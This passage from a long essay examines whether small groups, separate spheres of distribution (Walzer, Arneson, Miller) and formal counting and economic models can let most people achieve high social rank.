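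Kaufman thought that members of such groups still recognize status in the rest of society. Even a devoted birdwatcher regards a senator or a film star as fairly important. He therefore suggested that standing within a group adds to a person's general standing. For example, Ruth, the best player in her chess club, and the club's weakest player might each have a general standing of 40, while a senator has 90. If the club adds 60 for its best player and 20 for its weakest, its members will see Ruth at 100, above the senator, and the weakest player at 60, above an outsider at 50 but below the senator. This is less flattering to members than a ranking that places all of them above every outsider.

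Bonuses from different groups add up only among people who value all of those groups. If Ruth's choir added 30, she would have 100 at the chess club and 70 at choir practice, and would have 130 only among people who valued both. Kaufman could combine the bonuses from all his own groups only among contra dancers who worked at Google and belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thought there were more than five such people.

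In Kaufman's account, villagers get comfort from thinking about outsiders and ranking them lower, whereas Rawls wanted people to stop thinking about those outside their associations.

Two villages can each stand above the other only if they are ranked on different scales. Kaufman compares them to drivers who all think they are above average, some because they are fast and others because they are safe or considerate. These drivers can all be right because each uses a different scale. Each village may likewise count belonging to it as a merit. If so, Kaufman's proposal combines small groups with a new scale for each, which can satisfy everyone who wants his own neighbours to look up to him, but not villagers who want the other village to admit that it is lower.

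### Somebody is last

Every group has someone at the bottom, so ten clubs have ten last places as well as ten first places. Kaufman would reply that a club's weakest player still ranks above outsiders. That may comfort him at home, but everyone he meets at the club is also a member, so membership gives him no advantage over them.

Nozick noticed something similar among students at prestigious colleges. Admission gave them the greatest sense of worth during their last two months of high school. Once everyone around them attended the same college, being there no longer set them apart, except perhaps when they went home for the holidays.

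Another reply is that being last in a small group may not be so bad. In *The Melancholy of Subculture Society*, the essayist Gwern describes a programmer who can compare himself with the users of a single programming language, so he need not compete with seven billion people for self-esteem. Someone who commits to the English Wikipedia has a few thousand rivals instead of 300 million Americans. Gwern says he would be content even in last place there, "As long as I know where I am!" He thinks having an unclear and extremely low place among strangers is what harms people. This is plausible for someone who wants recognition or a settled place, but a person who is content at the bottom no longer has much desire for rank, so the group has not satisfied that desire.

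Last place can also be temporary. *A Cyclic Theory Of Subcultures* gives the example of a karate class, in which beginners gain standing over the students who start after them. Status within the group is still zero-sum, however, and when recruitment stops, the newest students can overtake only one another.

Belonging to several groups offers more lasting protection against low status. Gwern quotes an exchange between the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Lanier had been involved in work with gang members in Oakland and observed that people were less likely to fight their superiors when they belonged to several overlapping hierarchies. Pinker said that if another driver insults him, he can remind himself that he is a tenured professor at Harvard. The idea is sensible, but most people hold less prestigious positions, and someone who ranks low in all his groups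 has no comparable position to recall.

Small groups may even make rivalry worse for people who are not last. Aristotle thought we envy our neighbours and equals because their success suggests that our failure is our fault. Pearson uses this observation to argue that Rawls paid too little attention to envy between peers. In 421 BC the Athenian general Nicias negotiated a peace with Sparta. According to Plutarch, his rival Alcibiades was so envious of the credit Nicias received that he set out to wreck the treaty.

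Pearson's case concerns political and economic competition, and one ancient biography doesn't show that members of a brass band behave like Alcibiades. But the example does show a limit of Rawls's mechanism, because the cornet player who stops comparing himself with the surgeon may compare himself more with the man in the next chair, who got the solo. Experiments with students and others, discussed later, help show how much comparisons with people nearby matter.

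### Looking down on outsiders

If each group ranks its lowest member above outsiders, each group looks down on everybody else. This is often harmless. For example, people who don't watch birds rarely learn what birdwatchers think of them, and probably wouldn't mind if they did.

A group's low opinion of outsiders matters much more when they want its good opinion or need something from it. If a village owns the only mill in the valley, its low opinion of people from other villages may affect whose grain gets ground. Rawls's equal rights and restraint in displaying wealth would help, because they govern how people treat outsiders without requiring admiration. Kaufman's villagers could keep their private ranking and still serve customers in the order they arrived. But equal treatment would frustrate people who want outsiders to defer to them.

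### When an outsider arrives

Contact with outsiders can spoil local success. In Nozick's example, a villager makes 15 out of 150 basketball jump shots, while each of the others makes only one. After a visit from Jerry West, a professional basketball star, the villager shoots as well as before but no longer thinks he is good.

When the best player in a village learns that outsiders play much better, he is still the best in the village, so he has lost nothing if that was all he wanted. If he wanted to be good by the standard of what people can do, he never was, and isolation had kept him from finding out. A small reference group is therefore more secure for people who value local rank for its own sake than for those who mistake it for rank in the wider world.

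Knowing about better players may hurt less than meeting them. Nozick thought people can more easily ignore someone who has done better if they don't have to face him every day. Wilkinson's high-school quarterback, for instance, could know all about Peyton Manning without feeling inferior to him. By this reasoning, the villager might recover from one visit by West but would have more trouble recovering if West moved in next door.

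Yudkowsky worried about the media because television can have some of the same effect as a neighbour. One of his readers thought the internet was better because people can choose a community of reasonable size and work to improve their standing in it. For example, a member of a mailing list can write better posts but can't do much about how he compares with Angelina Jolie.

### Leaving

People who rank low may leave. If the tenth-placed player quits a chess club because he hates being last, the ninth becomes last and may quit for the same reason. If the others follow in turn, the champion will eventually have nobody to play. Clubs survive because members also want games and company, and because the difficulty of leaving keeps some unhappy members from quitting. Yudkowsky observed that a hunter-gatherer could leave his band with a few friends and find food elsewhere, whereas people who leave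 a modern company to start their own need expensive equipment and new contacts.

Leaving a group is less of a problem if people can find another that suits them, but established groups can be hard to enter. Alexander belonged to Shireroth, an online simulation of a country, which had between ten and twenty members for about fifteen years. An advertising campaign once brought in thirty or forty applicants, but two months later membership was back to about a dozen. After Alexander set up mentoring and wrote guides, newcomers stayed for perhaps three months instead of two. The only recruitment method that worked was to wait for people to found their own simulated countries and take in members of those that failed. This is one hobbyist's experience, but it suggests that founding a small group may be easier than finding a place in one whose members already have all the friends they want.

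Some people leave small groups for larger ones, even though they may rank lower there. Alexander describes rationalists, people who try to improve their reasoning, who left close-knit groups in places such as Missouri and Australia for the San Francisco Bay Area. They expected a larger community to be better, but ended up at its edges. A reader of *Dunbar's Function* knew immigrants to Canada who earned more than before but were despondent for a time because their social position had fallen. People may mind having richer neighbours and still move for higher pay or a better future for their children, though another reader took migration as evidence that they don't much mind. Models of how people choose between groups have to account for both concern about rank and these other motives.

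Committing to a small group can also make it harder to return to the wider society. In *The Melancholy of Subculture Society*, Gwern presents a critic's argument that there is too little time to succeed both in a demanding subculture and in the wider society. Someone who divides his effort may do badly in both, so he has a reason to commit to the subculture. If he later finds he cares what the wider society thinks, he will be years behind.

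## Arguments for separate spheres of distribution

Someone who gives most of his time to a brass band or a chess club still needs a doctor, a school for his children and a say in how his town is run. If money buys all of these, the richest families will be ahead in nearly everything outside the club. The third form of the proposal would allow some people to have more money than others but stop them from using it to get ahead in everything else.

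The American political philosopher Michael Walzer developed the idea of separate spheres of distribution in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He explained how an advantage in one area can become an advantage in every area, which matters to anyone who wants a high overall rank. Because he was writing about justice, he did not ask how many people would be content with their rank.

### Monopoly and dominance

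Walzer distinguished the complaint that a good such as money is monopolized from the complaint that it is dominant. A person or group has a monopoly of a good if they hold it against all rivals. A good is dominant if the people who have it can use it to get many other goods. According to *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice* (Knoll 2019), Walzer considered dominance the central issue and did not think that a monopoly within one sphere was always wrong.

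Suppose a town needs a new clerk, its only surgeon has one free hour, and its council is about to award a medal. Ruth is the best-qualified candidate for clerk, Daniel has appendicitis, and Miriam has pulled two children out of the river. If money is dominant, Simon, the richest man in town, can have all three goods. He bribes the council to appoint him clerk, pays the surgeon to look at his sore knee while Daniel waits, and gets the medal for buying the town a bandstand.

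Walzer thought each good has a meaning in the society that produces it, and that this meaning determines how people should distribute it. Office should go to the qualified, medical care to those who need it and public honour to those who deserve it. By these standards Ruth becomes clerk, Daniel sees the surgeon and Miriam gets the medal. Simon keeps his money and can still buy a sailing boat. A sphere is a good, or set of goods, with its own standard of distribution. Walzer's general rule was that nobody should receive one good merely because they have another, without regard to what the first good means.

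In a society with what Walzer calls complex equality, a person's standing in one sphere neither hurts nor helps them in another. If Ruth beats Daniel to an office, they are unequal in that sphere. But Walzer said they would not be "unequal generally" so long as her office did not bring her better medical care, better schools for her children or business opportunities.

An alternative to separate spheres is to give everyone the same amount of money. Walzer called this simple equality and thought it would not last. *Against "Complex Equality"* (Arneson, 1990) gives an example in which three people start with equal money and one spends all of his on cotton candy, so the seller ends up with more than the others. A state that kept correcting such differences would need great power, and Walzer feared that people would then compete to control the state.

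Arneson replies that this objection works only against insisting on exact equality whatever the consequences. A government could ignore small differences, reduce large ones and weigh equality against its other aims. It could also tax Simon and forbid him to buy the clerk's job. A modest tax would still leave him the richest man in town, but he would have less to spend on bribes.

Somebody also has to enforce the separation. Walzer hoped that ordinary people would do most of this within their own spheres, as when a surgeon refuses a bribe. Knoll points out that Walzer also relied on political power to defend the boundaries, but didn't explain how to stop officials from using that power to get other goods for themselves. Knoll borrows a remedy from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who recommends dividing power among several bodies and relying on citizens who are ready to challenge the government.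 If Walzer's theory needs these protections, a town can't remove the advantages of wealth just by giving its officials more power.

### Disputes about what goods mean

The same good can mean different things. In Walzer's example, bread may be the staff of life, the body of Christ or a means of hospitality. A reason that is right for one good may also be wrong for another. In *Walzer and Justice*, Reiner (2025) gives the example of affection, which is a good reason to begin a romance but a nepotistic reason for an official to give someone a post.

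However, people often disagree about what goods mean. An early review by Mullenix, *The Limits of Complex Equality* (1984), objected that Walzer took too little account of social diversity and offered no clear way to settle such conflicts. Medical care is one example, because people both sell it and need it. Arneson adds that Christian Scientists do not regard a doctor's treatment as a good at all.

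Reiner defends Walzer's method using Walzer's argument about medical care in the United States. Walzer argued that modern people care deeply about living long and avoiding pain, and that few of them would choose a short and glorious life, as Achilles did. He thought that selling medical care was hard to reconcile with these values. He did not claim that most Americans already wanted the state to provide care according to need. A critic would have to show that Americans care less about long life than Walzer thought, or that a market in medical care is compatible with caring about it.

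This defence shows how people who disagree about policy can still reason from shared beliefs. It helps less when the shared beliefs place some people below others. Arneson observes that under feudalism the accepted meaning of honour gave lords authority over serfs, so a feudal society could distribute honour as Walzer's theory required. A society can even approve of converting one good into another. The sociologist Andrew Walder found that party officials in Chinese factories gave consumer goods to workers who supported the party line, and that employees generally did not think this illegitimate.

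Takahashi, in *Complex Equality as an Approach to Relational Equality*, imagines a community that believes women need less education than men because their main task is to have children. If its members also believe women need jobs less for the same reason, women will do worse in both spheres, although nobody has used one good to get another. Separating the spheres can't correct a prejudice that people apply in all of them, even though it can stop an advantage in one from spreading to the others.

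In *Money and Complex Equality*, Waldron (1995) argues that Walzer misunderstood how money influences the meanings of goods and was wrong to sort goods mainly by whether people may exchange them for money. Waldron gives a different explanation of why some sales are wrong, and thinks people should re-examine what goods mean to them.

Banning the sale of a good may do little to separate it from wealth. Simon can't buy the clerk's job for his daughter, but he can pay for years of tutoring that make her the best-qualified candidate. The council can then appoint her on merit, without anyone breaking the rule. Reiner reports that Walzer knew one good could be converted into another in "subtle and indirect" ways along lines of class, ethnicity and race. To weaken the link between wealth and the job, the town would have to improve other children's schooling as well as forbid bribes.

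### When the same people win everywhere

Arneson's main objection would apply even if a town could stop both the bribes and the tutoring. Suppose Simon is rich because customers like what he sells. He is also the best candidate for clerk, and he deserves the medal because he rescued the children himself. Saul comes last by all these standards. Each good has gone to the right person for the right reason, so Walzer's conditions hold, yet Simon ranks above Saul in every sphere.

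The definition of complex equality also does not limit the size of the gaps. The winner in each sphere may have an enormous lead, and the loser may have almost nothing. Arneson concludes that complex equality is equality "only in a Pickwickian sense", meaning that Walzer has given the word "equality" a meaning of his own. The size of a gap does not affect rank, since Simon is first whether he owns twice as much as Saul or a thousand times as much. But it does affect what Saul can afford, and probably how far beneath Simon he feels.

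Walzer anticipated part of this objection and gave two answers. First, he expected many small inequalities, with different groups ahead in different spheres. Arneson finds no argument for this expectation and thinks a free market is likely to produce large differences in wealth. Second, Walzer said that if the same people did win in every sphere, this would strongly suggest that a society of equals was not a real possibility. Arneson thinks this concedes the point, because if a society can satisfy complex equality and still not be a society of equals, then complex equality is at best a means to some other kind of equality, which Walzer has not described.

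Arneson grants that one can imagine a society in which separate spheres produce equal results. This does not show that separate spheres and equality go together, just as imagining a dictator who respects everyone's freedom does not show that dictatorship and freedom do. Separate spheres are less likely to produce equality if the same traits bring success in several of them. The traits that help people do well at school, for example, may also help them earn more, stay healthy, attract partners and gain influence.

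Walzer was optimistic because human talents are varied, and include strength, artistic creativity, mechanical skill, endurance and compassion. Each talent might follow a bell curve, with a few people far above the rest, but the same few need not be at the top of every curve. Reiner reports that Walzer thought it worth making a "democratic wager" that they are not. The goods people want are just as varied, and people deserve some of them, such as treatment for appendicitis, regardless of talent.

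The wager is probably right if it is only that hardly anyone will be first at everything. But Arneson's objection is still serious if the same people are usually well ahead and the same others usually well behind. Takahashi suggests one way this could happen. An ambitious person who wins political office will probably also try harder than others to get good medical care, schools and business opportunities, so he may do better in all these spheres even if his office gives him no help.

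Preventing people from using their rank in one sphere to gain rank in another removes only one reason for their ranks to be similar. If Simon became clerk because he was rich, a rule against bribery can stop him from buying the office. If he owes both his wealth and his office to ambition, the rule won't affect either. Surveys can measure how closely people's ranks agree across spheres, and even a moderate correlation means that fewer people rank high in at least one sphere than if their ranks were unrelated.

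In *Response*, Walzer (1995) reconsidered the possibility of complex equality and discussed the danger of complex inequality. He insisted that complex equality was a real form of equality. People would be more equal "on some measure" than they are now, and some people's dominance over others would decline radically. Knoll takes this to mean equal freedom from domination, and quotes Walzer's earlier hope for a society with "no more bowing and scraping". On this reading, Simon may come out ahead in every sphere as long as he can't dominate Saul.

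Arneson had already disputed the connection between separate spheres and freedom from domination. He defines domination as having a great deal of control over another person's life when that person has no such control over yours and has good reason to find this galling or degrading. Separation does not guarantee freedom from domination, because a factory owner whose authority is supposed to end at the factory gate, or a preacher whose authority is supposed to end at the church door, may still be a tyrant inside. But it still helps a worker if his employer is not also his magistrate, because the two can then meet as equals in some places.

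*The Adjudicating Citizen* (1999) connects the spheres with equality differently, proposing that citizens set the boundaries between spheres with complex equality as their aim. It finds Walzer's thesis of autonomous spheres too restrictive, using medical care and social security as examples. The proposal would partly meet Arneson's objection, because citizens who saw the same people winning in every sphere could change the boundaries. But they would sometimes have to depart from a good's accepted meaning. Arneson's example is affirmative action in American universities, which may make wealth more equal but conflicts with the common belief that places should go to the best-qualified applicants.

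### Miller's equality of status

The political theorist David Miller revised Walzer's theory in 1995. He did not think social meanings must determine how people distribute each good. He described the goal as equality of status, in which people deal with one another as individuals with particular abilities, needs and achievements, unhindered by differences of status. In a passage Knoll quotes, Miller says that separate inequalities can offset one another so that "no one can be picked out as an all-round winner".

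A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose Ruth, Daniel and Miriam have these places in three spheres:

| | Office | Wealth | Honour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Daniel | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Miriam | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Across the three spheres of office, wealth and honour, Ruth ranks above Daniel in two, Daniel ranks above Miriam in two, and Miriam ranks above Ruth in two. Counting these wins puts no one first, and adding up their places ties them at six each. Unless they share a way of weighing office against wealth and honour, they have no overall ranking.

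This argument fails in the case Arneson described. We can tell that a man with a better office and more money is ahead without knowing how much the office is worth in money. If one person leads another in every sphere, he ranks higher under any weighting that gives each sphere some importance. Miller's argument therefore depends on people having different ranks in different spheres, as Walzer's did.

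Takahashi considers Miller's answer to this more convincing than Walzer's. Miller argued that people judge status by comparing individuals or groups with society as a whole, not by comparing one individual with another. Men can look down on a particular woman because she is a woman only if women in general do worse than men. Equality of status therefore requires only that no social group outrank the others in all or many of the important spheres. A few people like Simon could come first in every sphere without creating a ruling class.

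Miller's revision makes his condition easier to meet but changes what meeting it would achieve. Saul would not belong to a despised class, though he would still be behind Simon in everything. That may be enough for Saul if he only wanted to avoid contempt for people of his kind, but the revision does not help him if he wanted not to rank below Simon.

Miller discussed a schoolboy who wins all the honours in examinations, sports and the arts through talent and hard work. He didn't think this was unjust, but he found it regrettable that the other children won nothing. Takahashi objects that the example does not involve unequal status on Miller's own definition, since the honours reflect only the boy's abilities and efforts. This criticism is fair, and it also shows that the other children can have equal status and still lack the rank they want.

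Equal status might also break down if one sphere, such as income, became so important that people judged everyone by it. This resembles Farrell's objection that people share a ranking of scales. Miller replied that there was no conclusive evidence of one sphere dominating in this way, and that status differences had usually arisen because people were advantaged or disadvantaged in several spheres at once. That makes coincidence between spheres the main danger, as Arneson thought. Miller also believed that a society could find ways to keep any single sphere from dominating.

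Takahashi defends Miller's general approach as a form of relational equality, the view that equality is about how people treat one another, not about giving everyone equal shares. Takahashi adopts the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account, in which two people relate as equals if their equally important interests have the same influence on their joint decisions. A teacher can have authority over an adult pupil without violating this. A chess champion and a darts champion can likewise treat each other as equals when they meet, even if one is better known.

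Takahashi also uses an example from the philosopher Debra Satz, who described the Titanic as having enough lifeboats only for first-class passengers. This treats the other passengers as though their lives did not count. The first-class passengers could have finer cabins, or even higher standing in society, without having a better claim to a seat in a lifeboat.

### Removing overall rank without giving everyone a high one

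Separate spheres could remove the overall ranking and still leave most people without a high rank anywhere. A town of 101 people might have only two spheres, office and wealth, that rank everyone in opposite orders. The person with the highest office is the poorest, the second-highest is the second-poorest, and so on. Nobody is ahead of anyone else in both spheres, and if people count the two equally, everyone ties. Yet the person in the middle comes 51st in each, and 81 people are outside the top ten in both.

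The same town could instead have 101 clubs, each with a different champion, while everyone agreed that wealth mattered more than all the clubs together. Every resident would be first at something, but the town would still have an overall ranking, with the richest person at the top. This would suit someone who wants to be best at one thing, but someone who wants to avoid ranking below his neighbours overall would be better off in the town with two opposite spheres.

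Adding spheres may also create fewer desirable places than one would expect. Daniel was first in line for the surgeon because he was the sickest, and nobody would envy him for that. Distributing a good by need protects people who do badly in other spheres, but it does not usually give anyone a rank to be proud of.

Reiner explains that Walzer wanted citizens to have equal standing in their democracy and a minimum of respect, but also wanted special honours to continue, because admiration loses its meaning if everyone receives the same amount. Walzer was not trying to give everyone a high rank. People who want special honours must still compete for them, and most will not win.

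Separate spheres most benefit people who want not to be below anyone else overall. In the town with two opposite spheres, all 101 residents can satisfy this desire at once, provided none of them insists on a weighting that puts him lower. Complex equality can also help people who are content to lead by their own weighting, because there is no agreed ranking to prove them wrong. But all-rounders, such as the person who came 51st in both spheres, do not lead under any weighting.

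Separate spheres do least to satisfy a desire for agreed first place overall. When money was dominant, only Simon could satisfy that desire. Once office, medical care and honour go to people for separate reasons, and different people lead in each, there may be no agreed first place overall. Simon might come to care only about being the richest man in town, which he still is. If he still wants to be first overall, he has lost that position and nobody else has gained it.

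## Counting arguments and formal models

However a town separates its spheres of status, only a tenth of its people can be in the top tenth of any one sphere. In general, if a scale ranks people without ties, no more than a share *q* of them can be in the top *q*. A person's percentile is the percentage of the other people who rank below them, so the top person is at 100 and the bottom person is at 0. The average percentile is always 50, however much people practice, because one person in every pair ranks above the other.

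Having several scales doesn't change this if everyone weights them the same way. If all the residents average their percentiles in chess, piano and singing using the same weights, the average of their results is still 50. It can rise above 50 only if people give more weight to the scales on which they do well.

### Three people and three scales

Ruth, Daniel and Miriam tied when they counted office, wealth and honour equally. The order was Ruth, Daniel, Miriam in office; Daniel, Miriam, Ruth in honour; and Miriam, Ruth, Daniel in wealth. A first place earns three points, a second two and a third one. If Ruth gives half the weight to office, where she leads, and a quarter to each of the others, she has 2.25 points, Daniel has 2 and Miriam has 1.75. Daniel can do the same with honour and Miriam with wealth, so all three come first by their own weightings. Any weight above a third on the sphere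 a person leads is enough, if they divide the rest equally.

The example works because a different person leads each sphere. If the three orders were random and unrelated, that would happen only two times in nine. In a town of 100 people with 100 unrelated scales, there are enough first places for everyone, but on average about 63 people would hold them all and the other 37 would be first at nothing.

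### How many people rank highly somewhere

Few people need to be first, so it is more useful to count those who come in the top tenth, or some other share *q*, on at least one scale. If scales are independent, meaning that a person's rank on one tells us nothing about his rank on another, the count is simple. His chance of missing the top *q* on one scale is 1 − *q*. His chance of missing it on all of *d* scales is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *d* times. The share of people who reach the top *q* somewhere is therefore

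1 − (1 − *q*)^*d*.

By this calculation, 41 per cent of people are in the top tenth of at least one scale when there are five scales, 65 per cent when there are ten and 90 per cent when there are 22. Each new scale brings fewer people into a top tenth for the first time, because more of those it ranks highly are already in the top tenth of another. In a town of 1,000 with ten scales, there are enough top-tenth places for every resident to have one, but about 349 residents hold none, 387 hold one and 264 hold two or more. If nobody could hold more than one, ten scales would be enough for the whole town.

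The number of scales needed depends heavily on the threshold. With four independent scales, 94 per cent of people are in the top half of at least one, but a society would need 230 such scales for 90 per cent of people to be in the top hundredth of at least one. A few scales can therefore satisfy nearly everyone who wants to be better than average at something, but satisfying nearly everyone who wants to be outstanding would take far more.

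Assuming independence overstates the number of winners if the same people tend to do well at everything, because the winners then overlap more. A simple model treats a person's score on each scale as the sum of two parts that each follow a bell curve. One part is common to all the scales, like the ambition that helped Simon in every sphere, and the other is specific to each scale. If the two parts vary equally, the correlation between any two scales is 0.5, where 0 means the scales are unrelated and 1 means they rank everyone identically. The table shows the share of people who reach the top tenth on at least one scale.

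| Number of scales | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 22 | 90% | 53% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% | 10% |

Ten status scales correlated at 0.5 put about as many people in the top tenth of at least one scale as five independent scales do. Even with a hundred scales correlated at 0.5, a quarter of the population is not in the top tenth of any.

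Correlation also affects who is left out. With ten scales correlated at 0.5, someone who is average on the factor common to all the scales has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the top tenth on at least one. Someone one standard deviation above average on that factor, ahead of about 84 per cent of people, has a 90 per cent chance, while someone one standard deviation below has about a 2 per cent chance. Arneson's worry about people who come last in every sphere is therefore serious even when the correlation is far from perfect. High ranks on new scales mostly go to people who were already doing fairly well, unless the scales reward something quite different from the old ones.

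The formula also applies to Hanson's comparison between being in the top 4 per cent on one of five scales and being in the top 20 per cent on a common scale. If the five scales are independent, 18.5 per cent of people are in the top 4 per cent on at least one, somewhat fewer than the 20 per cent on the common scale. If the scales have a correlation of 0.5, the share falls to about 14 per cent.

### How many people can lead a small group

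In a group of *g* people without ties, a share 1/*g* come first. Someone who belongs to *m* groups, with independent ranks in each, is first in at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − 1/*g*)^*m*.

A person who belongs to five groups of 30 has a 16 per cent chance of being first in at least one. With five groups of ten, the chance is 41 per cent. Smaller groups improve the odds, but more of them are needed. A town of 10,000 in which everyone belongs to five groups of ten needs 5,000 groups, each with its own meetings and its own way of telling who is best. The ranks must also be independent of one another. If all five of Ruth's groups are chess clubs, she may well lead all five, leaving none for the other members to lead.

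With five groups of ten, 41 per cent of people are first in at least one group, and 41 per cent are last in at least one. About 15 per cent are both, which leaves 26 per cent who are first somewhere and last nowhere. The five groups would suit everyone who is first somewhere if one success is enough for them, but over a third of these people would be unhappy if, like some people in Nozick's model, they can't bear a single failure.

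Dividing a group doesn't raise the average percentile. Suppose a chess club of 20 splits into two clubs of ten. The average place improves from 10.5 to 5.5 only because each club has fewer places, and the average member still ranks above half of the others. If the stronger ten form one club and the weaker ten another, the player who was eleventh, above 47 per cent of the other members, is now first, and the player who was tenth, above 53 per cent, is now last. The split creates an extra first place and an extra last place, so it helps if the benefit of being first outweighs the harm of being last. It doesn't help if people care equally about every step in rank.

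### Investing in what one values

These calculations treat people's scores as given, but people choose what to practise. *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments* (Santos-Pinto and Sobel, 2005) shows that this choice alone can lead most people to rate themselves highly. In the model, an ability such as driving depends on several skills, and people disagree about how much each skill contributes. Each person spends an initial endowment, such as free time, on the skills he thinks will most improve his driving. He then judges everyone else's driving by his own view of how much each skill contributes.

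Suppose Ruth and Daniel each have 100 hours to practise driving. Ruth thinks parking matters twice as much as motorway driving, and Daniel thinks the opposite. In one version of the model, a driver's score is the sum of each skill's weight times the square root of the hours spent on it. Ruth does best by her own standard if she spends 80 hours on parking and 20 on motorways, which gives her a score of 22.4. Daniel spends his hours the other way round and scores only 17.9 by Ruth's standard. If he kept the same split, he would need about 156 hours to match her score by her standard, and she would need as many to match his by his standard.

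If people differ only in how they weight the skills, everybody considers himself the best driver. If they also differ in their endowments, not everyone can consider himself the best, but Santos-Pinto and Sobel prove that at least a tenth of people still put themselves in the top tenth, and the same holds for every other fraction. The share is strictly larger if people with different weights always choose different skills. The proof assumes that endowments are unrelated to weights, but not that anyone misjudges a skill or wants a high opinion of himself. People simply try to become good at driving, and they rate themselves highly as a side effect.

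The result adds to Nozick's account, which left open where people's weightings come from. It also partly answers the suspicion that people value whatever they happen to be good at. In this model, they are good at parking because they valued it first. Santos-Pinto and Sobel note that the same pattern would arise if people had fixed skills and chose their weights to match, as some psychologists have proposed. The two explanations make different predictions about traits people can't change. Basketball players can improve their free throws with practice, but not their height, so if tall players think height matters more than short players do, they have probably adjusted their values to fit their bodies. When they wrote, Santos-Pinto and Sobel knew of no study testing how much the effect depends on whether people can change a skill.

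Under some special assumptions, having more skills to choose from makes the effect stronger. Suppose each person thinks exactly two skills matter, and matter equally, and that every pair is equally likely. If there are four skills, two people have a one in six chance of caring about entirely different ones. If there are ten, the chance is 62 per cent. Each then thinks the other has wasted all his time. But if people thought every skill mattered a little, a longer list could weaken the effect by making them spread their efforts more thinly.

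A large enough endowment overcomes any difference in weights. If Daniel had 200 hours, he would be the better driver even by Ruth's standard. So in this model, too, one person can beat another at everything. People with small endowments tend to gain the most relative to where they started, since those at the top have little room to rise, but the poorest may still see many people ahead of them.

Some of the evidence is also awkward for anyone who uses the model to defend many scales. Santos-Pinto and Sobel describe a study in which students rated themselves above average at easy things, such as using a mouse and riding a bicycle, but below average at telling jokes, playing chess, juggling and programming. Chess and juggling are the sort of pursuits in which people are supposed to find a scale of their own. In the model, easy tasks can produce more flattering comparisons because people have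 more opportunity to improve at them. But Santos-Pinto and Sobel could not think of a realistic way for people to choose skills that would make most of them rate themselves below average.

### Paying people to rank low

In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), Robert Frank accepted that someone must rank low and asked what would persuade anyone to do so. Henderson summarizes the argument in *Status Over Money, Money Over Status*. Half the positions in any firm are always in the bottom half, so some workers can enjoy high rank only if others put up with low rank. The firm pays lower-ranked workers more than they produce to get them to stay, and higher-ranked workers accept less than they produce because they like being near the top.

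Suppose Ruth produces £60,000 worth of goods a year and Daniel £40,000, and each could earn that much by working alone. Ruth would give up £5,000 a year to work with someone she outranks, and Daniel would accept being outranked for an extra £3,000. If they join a firm that pays her £56,000 and him £44,000, the firm pays out exactly what they produce, and each is £1,000 better off by their own valuation. If Daniel wanted £6,000 to accept being outranked, no such bargain would be possible and they would do better to work apart.

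Frank's paper *Interdependent Preferences and the Competitive Wage Structure* reaches the general conclusion through an example. If workers care about relative income and can choose their co-workers, wages within a firm must vary less than the value of what workers produce. The firm becomes an implicit market in rank, which sorts workers by how much they will pay for rank. Compared with paying each worker the value of what they produce, this arrangement makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

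This reduces the harm that rank desires do, but it doesn't satisfy more of them. Daniel still ranks below Ruth and still dislikes it, though he has received something he likes more. The bargain also depends on people differing in how much they care about rank. If everyone wanted to be first and would accept nothing in exchange for giving it up, Frank's firm could not hire anybody for the lower positions.

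It also needs someone to arrange the payments. Gola (2022) points out in *On the Importance of Social Status for Occupational Sorting* that a firm takes account of how each new employee affects the others' feelings about their rank, because it has to pay them. An occupation consists of many separate firms, none of which considers how its hiring affects everyone else in the profession. Hobbies are much the same. A chess club could charge its weakest players a lower fee, but no one collects money from the world's best players to compensate everyone they outrank.

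Firms can offer titles as well as money. Henderson repeats Frank's example of a New York advertising agency with 1,100 employees, 150 of whom were vice presidents. It also had 11 senior vice presidents and 11 executive vice presidents above them. When a firm gives a title to many people, it needs further titles to set some of them apart, so the number of impressive titles can grow much faster than the number of senior positions.

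An employer may not want to distribute rank widely. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007), in *Contests for Status*, consider how to divide contestants into status classes to get the most output. The best arrangement always puts exactly one person in the top class. Depending on the distribution of ability, there may be many classes below it or only one. An organizer who wants people to work hard therefore has a reason to keep first place scarce, while one who wants them to be content might prefer to spread it across different contests.

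### Choosing between rank and better company

People who join a weaker club gain rank but lose the company of better players. According to Plutarch, Julius Caesar said he would rather be first in a village than second in Rome. *First in Village or Second in Rome?* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2007) models what happens when everyone faces this choice at once.

There are two clubs of equal size, A and B, with room for everybody between them. People differ in a single ability, and everyone agrees about who has more of it. A member's satisfaction with a club is

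*α* × *r* + *m*,

where *r* is the share of the club's members he outranks, *m* is the members' average ability, and *α* measures how much he cares about rank compared with good company. Everyone has the same *α*. A full club will accept a newcomer if he is better than its weakest member.

Suppose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *α* is 0.75. In the stable outcome, the best quarter of the population all join A, the worst quarter all join B, and the middle half divides evenly between them. The average ability is 0.69 in A and 0.31 in B. Miriam, whose ability is 0.5, would outrank a quarter of the members in A and three quarters in B. The higher rank in B exactly makes up for the weaker company, so she is indifferent between the two. A rejects the worst quarter, who would all rather join it because the better company would outweigh ranking last.

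If people care more about rank, the clubs become more alike, and once *α* reaches 1 in this example, both have the same mixture of members. If people care less about rank, the clubs separate further, and when *α* is 0.5 or below, everyone in the better half of the population is in A. Damiano and colleagues conclude that a school district makes rank within a school matter less when it gives fewer prizes and less attention to its best pupils. Families then compete harder for the school with the best pupils, and the schools become more unequal. In the version published in 2010, they add that more equality within organizations can still make the overall allocation more efficient.

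In the basic model, total satisfaction is the same however people divide themselves between the clubs. This is the most important result for the case for small communities, though it is mentioned only in passing. The average member of any club outranks half of it, and any good player one club gains is lost to the other. If Ruth moves to B and becomes its champion, everyone she overtakes there loses a little rank, while everyone who was below her in A gains a little. The changes in rank cancel out.

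This result assumes that each step in rank is equally valuable to everyone. When Damiano and colleagues assume instead that abler people benefit more from both rank and good company, the total depends on who joins which club, and people left to themselves mix more than would be best. They warn that other assumptions could lead to other conclusions about welfare. The model also has only one kind of ability, so nobody can escape a low rank by taking up a different activity, as a poor chess player might by joining a choir.

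### Models with several kinds of status

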